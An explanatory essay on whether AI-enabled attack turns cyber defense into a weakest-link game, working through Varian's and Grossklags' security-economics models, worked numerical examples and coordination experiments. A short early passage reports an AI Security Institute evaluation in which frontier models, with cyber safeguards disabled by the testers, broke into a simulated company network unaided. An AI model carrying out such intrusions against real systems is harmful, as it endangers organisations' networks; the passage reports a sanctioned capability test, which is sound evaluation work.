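# Does AI-enabled attack make cyber defense a weakest-link game?

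## What is a weakest-link game, and why ask whether cyber defense is one?

In a weakest-link game, everyone's protection equals the lowest effort anyone makes. The standard illustration is a flood wall, where the sea comes in over the lowest stretch however high the rest is. Security researchers later applied the idea to computer networks. Whether cyber defense is a weakest-link game affects whether it helps for each person or firm to run its own AI defender when attackers have frontier AI models (the most capable ones in existence). An AI defender is a system that finds flaws, watches for intrusions or responds to attacks on its owner's behalf. In a pure weakest-link game, even an excellent one gives a firm no extra protection while its neighbor has none, but if attackers only ever hurt the worst-defended firm, the same AI defender could be well worth its price.

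Attackers now have access to strong AI. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measure what the models can do, which is more than the public could get from them.

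Real attackers are using more ordinary tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said attacks have become cheaper largely because hacking frameworks are widely available, and attackers run them on cheap open models or illegally resold access. It found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit. Defenders have AI too, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

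There is less agreement on who should do the defending. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants individuals to have locally run AI that is loyal to them. His essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, is mainly about persuasion and online scams in making this case, not network intrusion. But he generally prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that hunt down all the wolves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario Buterin was answering, also prefers armor where it is an option, but doubts that it always is. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because body armor for everyone isn't feasible.

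*The dual use gap*, a 2026 forum post, raises a different worry about who is included when people say that AI will defend "us". A frontier lab can hire incident responders and use its own best model without limit, but a three-person startup or a volunteer who maintains software alone can't. Whether that gap should also worry well-defended organizations depends on how much other people's weak defenses put those organizations at risk.

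### Protection as a shared good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out of it. A network free of hijacked machines is roughly a public good for everyone connected to it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats a computer system's reliability as a public good because it often depends on many people's effort.

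Problems arise when one person's effort also benefits others. Such a benefit is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others who had no say in it. In *Economics*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson compares network insecurity to air pollution because people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear the full consequences, and careful users suffer from others' carelessness.

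Suppose two firms share a network, and each can spend 3 to clean up its machines. A cleanup is worth 2 to the firm that pays for it and 2 to the other firm, which then receives fewer attacks from the first firm's machines. The benefit to the other firm is called an externality. If both firms clean up, each pays 3, gets 4 in benefits and ends up 1 ahead. But each would do better by paying nothing and getting 2 from the other's cleanup. Doing less because others' efforts already protect you is called free riding. A firm that cleans up alone pays 3 for a benefit of 2, so neither firm cleans up.

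This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices that gives all defenders the highest total benefit, net of costs. Here, that is for both firms to clean up.

In the example, the benefits of the two cleanups simply add together. Plenty of defenses don't work that way.

### The four games

A contribution function is the rule that turns each defender's effort into the group's level of protection. Economists long assumed that the efforts were added together. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that other rules fit many real cases better. His example was an imaginary island called Anarchia. As Anderson retells it, each family maintains its own section of the flood wall, so the island's safety depends on the laziest family. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a city under missile attack, whose safety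 depends on the single best defensive shot.

Anderson also suggests that such differences shape governments. Medieval Venice was at risk of flooding, and its merchant families elected a Doge with near-dictatorial powers over flood defense. This sketch is too brief to rely on as history, but it shows why classifying defenses is useful. If a threat is weakest-link, that is a reason to give someone authority over the entire defense.

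Varian carried the classification over to computer systems, with three pictures of a city's defenses. In one, a single wall is as strong as the combined work of all its builders. In another, the wall varies in height and the city is as safe as its lowest point. In the last there are several walls, and only the tallest matters. Writing x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the efforts of n defenders and F for the resulting protection, the three rules are:

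- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian distinguishes F from the probability that the system works. He assumes that this probability rises with F, but by less with each additional unit.

*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives security examples for these rules and adds a new game. Total effort applies when an attacker tries to slow down a file transfer spread over many machines, because the speed depends on all of them together. Best shot applies to censorship, because a document stays public as long as one computer that serves it survives. Weakest link applies to an organization's perimeter, because one weak password or one infected computer lets the attacker in, and the attacker can often build on that foothold.

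Grossklags and colleagues add the weakest-target game, in which the attacker harms only the least protected defender. It is easy to confuse with the weakest-link game because the lowest effort decides the outcome in both. But in a weakest-link game everyone is harmed. When a flood wall fails at its lowest point, the families who built their sections high are flooded along with the family that didn't. In a weakest-target game, a spammer who needs some machines to send mail from, and doesn't care whose, takes over the easiest ones and leaves better-protected machines alone. Grossklags and colleagues think the game also suits attackers of limited skill who rely on automated toolkits.

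The table shows the outcome of each game for three defenders whose efforts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The total-effort row uses the average, as Grossklags and colleagues do, to keep the result on the same scale.

| Game | What decides protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum or average of all efforts | Everyone has protection of 0.5 |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | Everyone has protection of 0.2 |
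| Best shot | The highest effort | Everyone has protection of 0.8 |
| Weakest target | Whose effort is lowest | The attacker harms the defender at 0.2 and spares the other two |

Varian remarks that many real systems involve a mixture of these categories, and Anderson finds all three of Varian's rules in ordinary software development. The weakest-link rule applies when one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities by testing may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and overall security may also depend on the best effort of a single architect.

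### What counts as a link?

"Weakest link" is ambiguous unless we specify the links. They could be the flaws in one program, the machines in one firm or the organizations in an economy, and a game that fits one of these levels may not fit another.

A single exploitable flaw can be enough to compromise a program, however good the rest of its code is, so the weakest-link description fits most naturally at this level. Developers can do something about such flaws, but users mostly can't. Buterin's optimism about cybersecurity is largely about this level. He expects developers with strong bug-finding AI to remove the flaws before they release the software. If he is right, the AI that matters most to an ordinary user is the one the developers run.

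Inside a firm, the links are laptops, servers, accounts and passwords. AISI's simulated network is at this level. It shows that a model can get from a foothold to control of one company's systems, but not what happens to other companies. A firm also usually has someone in charge. In the games of Grossklags and colleagues, a single individual decides on protection for each player, and the players decide simultaneously. A firm whose IT department sets the rules for every laptop is therefore closer to one player than to a thousand. It may still have a terrible weak point, but its laptops aren't separate players who could free ride on each other.

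Nobody is in charge across organizations, and the choice between separate and collective defense is hardest at this level. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", which rely heavily on old software, staff their security roles poorly and struggle to install patches quickly. (A patch is a software change that removes a flaw, and it protects only the machines on which it is installed.) Some of these problems come from inertia, and some may come from a seemingly rational calculation that attackers won't bother with them.

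That calculation is a bet about the firm's own risk. If AI makes it a bad bet, the firm suffers for its own neglect. The NCSC warns of this when it says the margin for error is shrinking for organizations that fail to do the basics. Many firms could be badly hurt this way without cyber defense being a weakest-link game. It would be one only if a neglectful firm's breach also brought down careful firms, perhaps because the neglectful firm supplies them or because its hijacked machines attack them.

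The distinction also depends on what a defense does. Anderson cites work by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore on defenses that benefit only the people who use them, where the weakest link becomes low-hanging fruit. Their examples include spammers who guess enough weak passwords to replenish their supply of hijacked email accounts. A strong password protects its own account almost as well when other users' passwords are weak.

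### Systems that are not chains

Even at a single level, the chain metaphor can mislead. Hoepman's short essay *The Weakest Link Fallacy* calls the saying about the weakest link plainly wrong for properly designed systems, because engineers don't build them as chains. A plane can lose an engine and still land safely. A suspension bridge doesn't fall when one screw breaks. A burglar who defeats the lock on a house still has to get past the alarm, and an intruder who gets through a company's firewall still faces network monitoring and the antivirus software on each computer.

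This is defense in depth, in which an attacker must get past several defenses in sequence. If a lock stops nine burglars in ten and an alarm independently stops nine in ten of those who remain, one in a hundred gets through. But Hoepman's formula for the house combines the weakest lock with the alarm, so the doors and windows still form a weakest-link game among themselves. He proposes replacing the chain with a wall that attackers shoot at. Occasionally one hole is big enough to crawl through, but more often they need several.

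One of his examples involves no barrier. An electronic purse system can record every payment, detect when the same card number is used in two distant places, and send a blacklist to the card readers. Somebody who breaks a card can then abuse it only for a short time, which keeps the damage small.

Hoepman's argument works well against the slogan but is less reassuring, because it covers properly designed systems, which trailing-edge organizations often don't have. Layers also increase the number of holes an attacker needs, but the effort each hole takes can still fall. AISI's Zero Energy network had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in, yet both models got through. The argument also assumes that someone designed the system. An airline can insist on a spare engine, but no one planned how thousands of firms came to depend on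 each other's software and services.

### What would have to be true

A group of defenders is in a weakest-link game only if a breach of the least protected one harms all the others as badly as if they had been just as poorly protected. On a flat island, for example, seawater that comes over the lowest part of the seawall floods everyone. A customer list stolen from one shop does not harm the shop across the street in this way, unless something in the list gives access to the second shop's systems.

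The careful defenders must also have no affordable way to cut themselves off from the others. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks thinks that even Anarchia fails this test. He imagines a square island split down the middle between two owners, each with a shoreline equal to two sides of the square. An owner who distrusts the other can add a wall along the boundary, which is one side long. This raises the owner's cost by half and keeps the owner dry whatever the neighbor does.

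Brooks finds the same escape in wartime convoys. They left ships with engine trouble behind, so the slowest ship did not always set the pace, and the fast liner *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone. A firm that refuses connections from a careless supplier is doing the equivalent of building the inner wall. Brooks grants that the weakest-link property largely comes back when the owners rely on one shared wall along the shore, since raising one stretch then adds nothing. So whether the game is a weakest-link one depends partly on what the defenders have chosen to share and what they would lose by separating.

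Cyber defense is a weakest-link game only if strong effort elsewhere cannot make up for the weak point. It would not be one if a second layer of defense stood behind the breach, or if a capable outsider could remove the flaw from everyone's software at once.

Finally, attackers have to find the weak point and think it worth using. On Anarchia this takes no effort, because gravity carries water over the lowest stretch. A human attacker has to search, which used to require scarce skill. AI affects this condition most directly. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in November that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Easier search makes attackers more like water, because they can find the weak point more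 reliably. But it does not by itself spread the damage from one firm to the next, or stop a careful firm from building its own internal defenses.

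## How much will separate defenders do in each game?

A contribution function doesn't determine how much effort each defender will choose when none of them controls the others. Varian worked this out for total effort, weakest link and best shot using one simple model, in which each defender weighs the value of a working system against the cost of its own effort.

### The model

Defender i makes an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gets a value of vᵢ if the system works. The probability P that it works depends on the group's protection, F. Defender i's expected payoff is then:

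P(F(x₁, …, xₙ))·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

Since each extra unit of effort buys less safety than the last, a defender working alone should carry on until the next bit of effort is worth exactly what it costs. Economists call this the first-order condition:

vᵢ·P′(x) = cᵢ

Here P′ is the slope of P, or the safety gained per unit of additional effort. Dividing both sides by vᵢ gives P′(x) = cᵢ/vᵢ, so a defender's stopping point depends only on its benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ. A defender with a higher ratio stops later.

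One example is P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). With no effort the system always fails, with an effort of 1 it works 63% of the time, and with an effort of 2 it works 86% of the time. The slope of this curve is e^(−x), which is also the probability of failure, so a defender who values safety at 1 stops adding effort when the probability of failure has fallen to the defender's unit cost of effort.

Suppose three defenders, A, B and C, each value safety at 1 and have unit costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A might have a good security team, while C has old machines and nobody to look after them.

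| Defender | Unit cost | Effort it would choose alone | Safety it would reach alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| B | 0.2 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 |

### Total effort

When efforts add up, each defender has a target for the total and contributes only enough to make up what the others leave missing. The targets are 2.30 for A, 1.61 for B and 0.69 for C. If A is going to bring the total up to 2.30 anyway, B and C have no reason to contribute. If B put in 0.5, A would put in 0.5 less, and B would be no safer.

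In the only equilibrium, A makes all the effort. Safety is 1 − e^(−2.30) = 0.90. A's payoff is 0.90 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.67, while B and C get 0.90 each without making any effort. This is why the defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines the outcome under total effort.

To find the social optimum, count the benefit to all three defenders and use the cheapest source of effort, which is A:

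3e^(−X) = 0.1, so X = ln 30 ≈ 3.40 and safety is 1 − 0.033 ≈ 0.97

So the right defender does the work but stops too early, because two-thirds of the benefit goes to others. Varian notes that the wrong defender may also end up doing the work. Suppose a hospital values safety at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort, while a software company values it at 1 and pays 0.2. The hospital has the higher ratio of value to cost (10 against 5), so it does all the work, at five times what the company would have paid for the same effort.

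### Weakest link

In this game, any effort above the lowest is wasted. Each defender therefore matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the amount it would choose alone. C has the lowest benefit-cost ratio and won't go above 0.69, so A and B stop there too. This limits safety to 1 − e^(−0.69) = 0.50.

At the social optimum all three make the same effort. Raising it by one unit costs 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8 and benefits all of them:

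3e^(−x) = 0.8, so x = ln 3.75 ≈ 1.32 and safety is 1 − 0.267 ≈ 0.73

Even at the group optimum, the defenders are less safe here than under total effort, because all three must provide each unit of protection, including C at its high unit cost. Moving to the optimum would also lower C's payoff from 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.15 to 0.73 − 0.5 × 1.32 ≈ 0.07. A would gain about 0.17 and B about 0.11, so they could compensate C and still come out ahead, but nothing in the game requires them to.

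The figure of 0.50 is also only an upper limit. Suppose all three defenders make an effort of 0.3, which gives safety of 0.26. A defender who alone does more spends extra effort without making anyone safer. A defender who does less lowers everyone's safety, including its own, and loses more from that than it gains by saving effort. No defender benefits from changing its effort alone, so 0.3 is an equilibrium. The same reasoning holds for every shared level of effort from 0 to 0.69, so if the others make no effort, a defender's best response is to make none either.

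Varian takes the highest of these equilibria as the likely outcome because every defender prefers it to the others. He finds more support for this when the defenders move in turn and can see earlier choices. A can then safely choose 0.69, knowing that B and C will want to match it, so only the highest equilibrium remains.

Taking turns can reduce safety under total effort, because the first mover can commit to doing nothing. In the example without C, if A moves first and does nothing, B has to put in 1.61. Safety falls from 0.90 to 0.80, but A's payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.80.

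Theory gives a reason to doubt that defenders who move simultaneously will find the best weakest-link equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, studied softer rules in which low efforts count for more than high ones, but the lowest effort doesn't determine the outcome alone. Each of those games has only one equilibrium. As the rule approaches a pure weakest link, effort in that equilibrium approaches a level below that of the best weakest-link equilibrium, and the level is lower when there are more players. In a simple version of their example, the best equilibrium has everyone spending half their budget on protection, however many players there are. In the limit of the softer games, each player spends a third of their budget when there are two players, and only a seventeenth when there are sixteen.

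### Best shot

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort. The defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio exerts all the effort. Among the three defenders, this is again A, and safety is 0.90 in equilibrium and 0.97 at the optimum.

That is one possible outcome, but Cornes and Hartley show that a best-shot game can have several equilibria, each with a different sole provider. In the example, suppose B puts in 1.61 and A does nothing. Under total effort, A would top this up to 2.30. Under best shot, only the highest effort counts, so A would have to supply all 2.30 itself. That would leave A with 0.67, less than the 0.80 it gets by relying on B, so A does nothing and safety is 0.80. C could not be the sole provider, because A would rather supply 2.30 and get 0.67 than rely on C and get 0.50. The group's safety therefore depends partly on which of A and B expects the other to act.

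### What happens as the group grows

Adding a fourth defender never lowers safety under total effort and never raises the ceiling on safety under weakest link. A newcomer with a unit cost of 0.05 would take over from A and raise total-effort safety to 0.95, but the weakest-link ceiling would stay at 0.50. A newcomer with a unit cost of 0.8 would make no difference under total effort but would cut the weakest-link ceiling to 0.20. A newcomer with a unit cost of 1 or more would make no effort, so weakest-link safety would be zero.

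Varian puts this in terms of random draws. If defenders' costs vary, a bigger group will tend to contain both a cheaper cheapest member and a more expensive worst one. The first decides safety under total effort, and the second decides it under weakest link. (This also means that giving a capable AI system to one defender matters a great deal in one game and may not matter at all in the other.)

The result changes if all the defenders are identical. With a unit cost of 0.2 each, total-effort safety stays at 0.80 however many defenders there are, while the optimum rises to 0.93 for three and 0.98 for ten. The loss from free riding therefore grows with the group. Under weakest link, the optimum and the best equilibrium are both 0.80 at any group size. Every defender bears the same cost of 0.2 per unit of effort and gets the full benefit, so no one is tempted to free ride. Weakest-link groups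 fall short of the optimum in Varian's model because their members differ, or because they settle on a worse equilibrium.

### Making defenders pay for each other's losses

Liability can change these outcomes. In the total-effort game, Varian would fine the defender who can prevent failure most cheaply, and set the fine equal to everyone else's losses. In the example, A would pay 2 whenever the system failed. A's payoff becomes P − 2(1 − P) − 0.1x, so A stops adding effort when 3e^(−x) = 0.1, the condition for the social optimum.

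Lawyers call the defender in A's position the least-cost avoider. If B and C receive the fine as damages, they are fully compensated and do nothing. This causes no distortion because they also do nothing at the optimum. Varian calls this result delicate. Overly generous damages might make victims want the system to fail, and he expects any one failure to attract many plaintiffs, each asking for as much as possible.

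Full compensation would be disastrous under weakest link, because safety falls to zero as soon as one covered defender stops trying. Varian instead considers a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care at the socially optimal effort, 1.32 in the example, and a defender who falls short pays the others' losses if the system fails.

Suppose A and B meet the standard. While C is below it, another unit of effort is worth 3e^(−x) to C, because C would be paying for all three defenders' losses. Even at the standard of 1.32, that is 0.8, above C's unit cost of 0.5. So C raises its effort to the standard and stops there, because it is no longer liable. The same reasoning applies to A and B. Other equilibria remain, but Varian thinks the standard would give defenders an obvious level to settle on. He adds that a negligence rule works for any contribution function. But the court has to know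 every defender's costs and values to arrive at 1.32, which is more than anyone setting a real liability rule could expect to know.

### An attacker who responds

In the models so far, the system fails by chance and nobody attacks it. Varian ends with a short model of one defender and one attacker. The defender makes effort x, the attacker makes effort y, and the probability that the system works depends on x − y. Each unit of effort costs the attacker d, and the attacker gains w if the system fails.

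Varian concludes that the outcome depends on two ratios: the defender's cost over the value it protects (c/v) and the attacker's cost over its potential gain (d/w). If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make its maximum effort. For example, if both sides have a cost of 0.2, the defender's value is 1, and the attacker's gain is 0.5, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.4, so the attacker gives up. If cheaper tools cut the attacker's cost to 0.05, its ratio falls to 0.1 and it keeps attacking, unless the defender's cost has also fallen enough to keep its ratio lower.

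The algebra has a gap, though. Varian assumes that P flattens out as the defender's lead grows, which means that each unit of attack does more damage than the one before. The effort at which the attacker's marginal gain equals its marginal cost is then its worst choice, and it should either not attack at all or attack as hard as it can. Comparing the ratios is still a sensible guide to which side has more reason to keep going, but the result that the attacker quits and the defender relaxes requires further assumptions.

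### Large and small groups in the laboratory

All of this assumes that defenders calculate correctly and expect the others to do the same. Economists have tested this assumption by paying volunteers to play these games.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three contribution functions. When players chose simultaneously, they made only partial progress toward the ideal. This fits the argument that taking turns removes the bad weakest-link equilibria. But these games had only two players, and coordination turns out to be easier in pairs than in larger groups.

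The best-known test with larger groups is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people chose efforts from 1 to 7, over and over, without talking. After each round they learned the group's lowest effort. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives each player's payoff in dollars as:

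0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned $0.10. Because the players had identical payoffs, the best equilibrium was also the social optimum, and nobody could gain by free riding on it.

The large groups still collapsed. Crawford reports that 31% of players opened with an effort of 7 and only 2% with an effort of 1, so most people began with some hope. But after the third round the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups, according to Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. Among pairs who stayed together, 12 out of 14 reached 7. Weber also pooled the fifth-round results of several similar experiments:

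| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 (best) | Lowest effort was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Some of these samples are tiny, but the trend is clear. A rough calculation shows why group size matters. Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if they all choose 7 and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70. So 7 is the better choice only if the chance that all the others choose it is above 50%. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, but if there are 15 others acting independently, each has to be more than 95% likely to, so a player who thinks every one of them is probably going to choose 7 can still be right to choose 1.

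So the ceiling of 0.50 for the three defenders looks optimistic as a forecast for a large group. However, Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments that followed and concluded that such failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when the best outcome paid more, when effort cost less, when they played more rounds or when they could communicate. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the penalty for doing more than the minimum, players quickly converged on the top effort. But Devetag and Ortmann report that efforts collapsed again when the penalty came back, even though the players had just seen the group succeed.

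Weber found that a large group can succeed if it starts small. He began with two players and added others on a schedule until there were twelve. When newcomers could see the group's past results, several groups kept their lowest effort above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group stayed above 1 if it started with twelve players or if newcomers couldn't see those results. This is encouraging for a club of firms that admits members one at a time, but less so for firms already connected to thousands of others whose effort they can't see.

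### The three games side by side

In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) ran all three games with otherwise identical rules. Teams of four students played 20 rounds, keeping some of their money and putting the rest into a group project. Each member then received twice the average, the lowest or the highest contribution, depending on the game.

| Game | Average contribution, as a share of players' money | Group output, as a share of the maximum |
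|---|---|---|
| Total effort (average) | 31% | 31% |
| Weakest link | 22% | 13% |
| Best shot | 35% | 79% |

Average contributions differed by at most 13 percentage points across the games, but best-shot teams produced six times as much as weakest-link teams. In the total-effort game, players got back only half of each unit they contributed, so a purely selfish player would have given nothing. Players gave 40% at first and 10% by the last round. The total-effort and weakest-link games had only six teams each, and the best-shot game had twelve, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

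Croson and colleagues also excluded the least generous members from the group's earnings. Contributions rose to 88% under total effort and 99% under best shot. Under weakest link, output reached only 26%, not a statistically significant improvement. Generous members still earned only what the lowest contribution produced, so many gave up too. Output rose to 61% when the excluded members' shares went to everyone else.

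Players in a weakest-link game can do well. In *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011), groups of one strong and two weak players competed for a prize that the strong player valued more. The weak players left the work to the strong one under best shot, but under weakest link all three made similar efforts, close to the best equilibrium for the group, with almost no free riding. However, the groups had only three players each and were competing against a rival group.

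### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in the experiments so far knew exactly what each level of effort would achieve, which a security team doesn't. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) tested the effect of this uncertainty. Each member of a ten-person group got 20 tokens, and everyone lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. In the weakest-link version, the threshold was a minimum contribution from every member, set at either 15 tokens or an unknown number from 10 to 20. In the total-effort version, it was a group total of either 150 tokens or an unknown number from 100 to 200. Players could first announce how much they intended to give, but the announcements weren't binding.

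| Average chance of reaching the threshold | Known threshold | Unknown threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, with pledges | 90% | 15% |
| Weakest link, without pledges | 30% | 2% |
| Total effort, with pledges | 60% | 50% |
| Total effort, without pledges | 30% | 37% |

A known threshold combined with pledges worked very well under weakest link. Of the 100 players, 99 gave at least 15 tokens, and the one who didn't caused a whole group to fail. This partly supports Varian's hope that a clear standard of care would give defenders a level to settle on, in this case without any legal penalty.

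Hiding the threshold barely changed the average contribution. The damage came from a few players, including the 5% who gave nothing. If 5% of players give nothing, about 40% of groups of ten will include at least one of them by chance, and 40% of the groups were in fact certain to fail because someone had given too little. Other players could make up for the low contributors under total effort, but not under weakest link.

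When the threshold was unknown, cooperation broke down in the weakest-link groups, the opposite of what equilibrium theory suggested. High contributions can still be an equilibrium in the weakest-link game because every player remains critical to the outcome, whereas under total effort each player matters only a little and that equilibrium disappears. The total-effort result is less settled, because earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that an unknown threshold cut success from 80% to 7%. Carlsson and colleagues think the results may differ because their own players mostly kept their pledges, but they can't be certain.

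## What changes when defenders can insure themselves or push attacks onto others?

In Varian's games, a defender only decides how much effort to put into protection. In practice, firms can also limit their losses by preparing to recover from an attack, for example by keeping backups, or by becoming harder to attack than their neighbors in the hope that the attacker goes elsewhere. Backups make it easier for firms to give up on shared protection. Competing to be the less attractive target can make firms spend too much on security, with little benefit to them as a group.

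### Protection and backups

Grossklags and colleagues built games in which defenders can insure themselves or push attacks onto others. They distinguish self-protection, such as a firewall, which makes a successful attack less likely, from self-insurance, such as a backup, which reduces the loss if an attack succeeds. A firm's firewall may also help others, but its backups help only that firm, and they work just as well if everyone else is careless.

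Each of N identical defenders starts with wealth M. An attack arrives with probability p and costs L if it succeeds. Defender i chooses a level of protection eᵢ and a level of self-insurance sᵢ, both from 0 to 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. The expected payoff is:

Uᵢ = M − pL(1 − sᵢ)(1 − H) − b·eᵢ − c·sᵢ

H is the group's protection, which depends on everyone's efforts through the contribution function. The expected loss, pL, falls to zero if either sᵢ or H reaches 1. The assumption about sᵢ overstates what backups can do, since they can restore files but can't undo the theft of customers' data.

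Unlike in Varian's model, each unit of effort adds the same amount of safety, which pushes defenders toward all-or-nothing choices. Combining full backups with protection is never worthwhile, because a defender with full backups has no losses left to prevent.

Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of happening and would cost 1,000, so the expected loss is 200. Full protection costs 20 and full backups cost 50. Protection is the better deal as long as everyone provides it.

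### The three shared-protection games

Under total effort, H is the average of all efforts. One defender who goes from no protection to full protection raises the average by 1/N, which saves that defender pL/N. This covers the cost only if pL/N is more than b, or:

pL > bN

In the example, protection is worth buying only in groups of fewer than ten. Among 100 defenders, protection would cost each one 20 but reduce its own expected loss by only 2, so they all buy backups for 50 instead. If all of them had paid 20 for protection, no attack would have succeeded. A planner who could give orders would require protection whenever b is less than both pL and c, however large the group.

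Small groups can also remain unprotected because no firm gains by protecting itself alone. In a group of five, a firm does best to protect itself if the other four do. If none of them do, protection costs the firm 20 and still leaves an expected loss of 160, so it buys backups instead. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, calculate how much protection the others must provide before the firm does best to join them, which in this case is 3.25 out of a possible 4.

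Under weakest link, backups change which outcomes are stable. In Varian's version, any shared level of effort from zero up to a ceiling could be an equilibrium. When backups are available, a defender who matches a lowest effort of e pays 20e and still expects to lose 200(1 − e). The total is less than 50, the price of backups, only if e is above 150/180, or about 0.83. The general threshold is (pL − c)/(pL − b). *Security Games with Market Insurance*, by Johnson, Böhme and Grossklags, restates the result that everyone protecting at any one level between this threshold and 1 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone relying on backups.

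Defenders who rely on protection have to trust every other member of the group, which they don't have to do if they rely on backups. Group size therefore matters even though the defenders are identical. Suppose each defender has a 1% chance of doing nothing, perhaps because someone forgot to renew a contract. The chance that at least one does nothing is about 10% in a group of ten, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in a group of 100.

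A defender who expects the other 99 to be this reliable can protect itself for 20, but it still faces an expected loss of about 126 because any one lapse exposes everybody. Backups cost 50, so they are the better choice. With these numbers, protection is better than backups only in groups of up to 17. Once some members switch to backups, the rest have even less reason to protect themselves. The laboratory groups of 14 to 16 that collapsed to the lowest effort didn't have a safe alternative like this, and a cheap one should make a collapse more likely.

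Insurance bought from a company can work differently from backups. Johnson and colleagues assume that defenders dislike risk and that insurers charge a fair premium, equal to the expected loss. The premium then falls as the group's protection rises, so partial protection combined with full insurance can be an equilibrium. But the insurer must observe the whole group's protection level to set this premium. The equilibrium in which everyone relies on backups also remains whenever backups cost less than the expected loss.

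The sole-provider equilibria that Cornes and Hartley described also exist in the best-shot game, so Grossklags and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the game has no protection equilibrium. They reason that identical defenders who move at the same time will all protect themselves, then all free ride, and so on forever. In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags make the narrower claim that there is no equilibrium in which all the defenders protect themselves. A planner can pick the sole provider, and protecting 100 defenders then costs 20 in total.

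### Staying ahead of the least protected defender

In the weakest-target game, a defender only has to be slightly better protected than the least protected one. Grossklags and colleagues first assume that an attack on the least protected defender always succeeds. Suppose that full protection now costs 100, twice as much as backups, and that everyone starts with no protection. One defender can escape an expected loss of 200 by adding a little protection. The others then have to add slightly more, and protection rises until it costs about as much as backups. Then one defender drops to zero protection and relies on backups. The rest can cut their protection to just above zero, and it starts rising again.

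No fixed set of choices is stable, so the equilibrium is one in which each defender chooses at random, with the right odds, and the others can't reliably stay just ahead. Every option a defender might pick must then have the same expected cost, or the defender would stop picking it. Backups always cost 50, so each defender's total expected cost is 50 whatever the size of the group. The equations of Grossklags and colleagues give this breakdown:

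| Defenders | Chance of choosing backups | Average spending on backups | Average spending on protection | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 37.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 25.0 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 14% | 7.1 | 38.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.7 | 48.8 | 0.5 |

In a large group, any one defender is unlikely to be the least protected, so nearly everyone spends on protection and bets that someone else will have less. This is sensible for each defender, but the attacker still breaks into the least protected machine, so the spending only changes whose machine that is.

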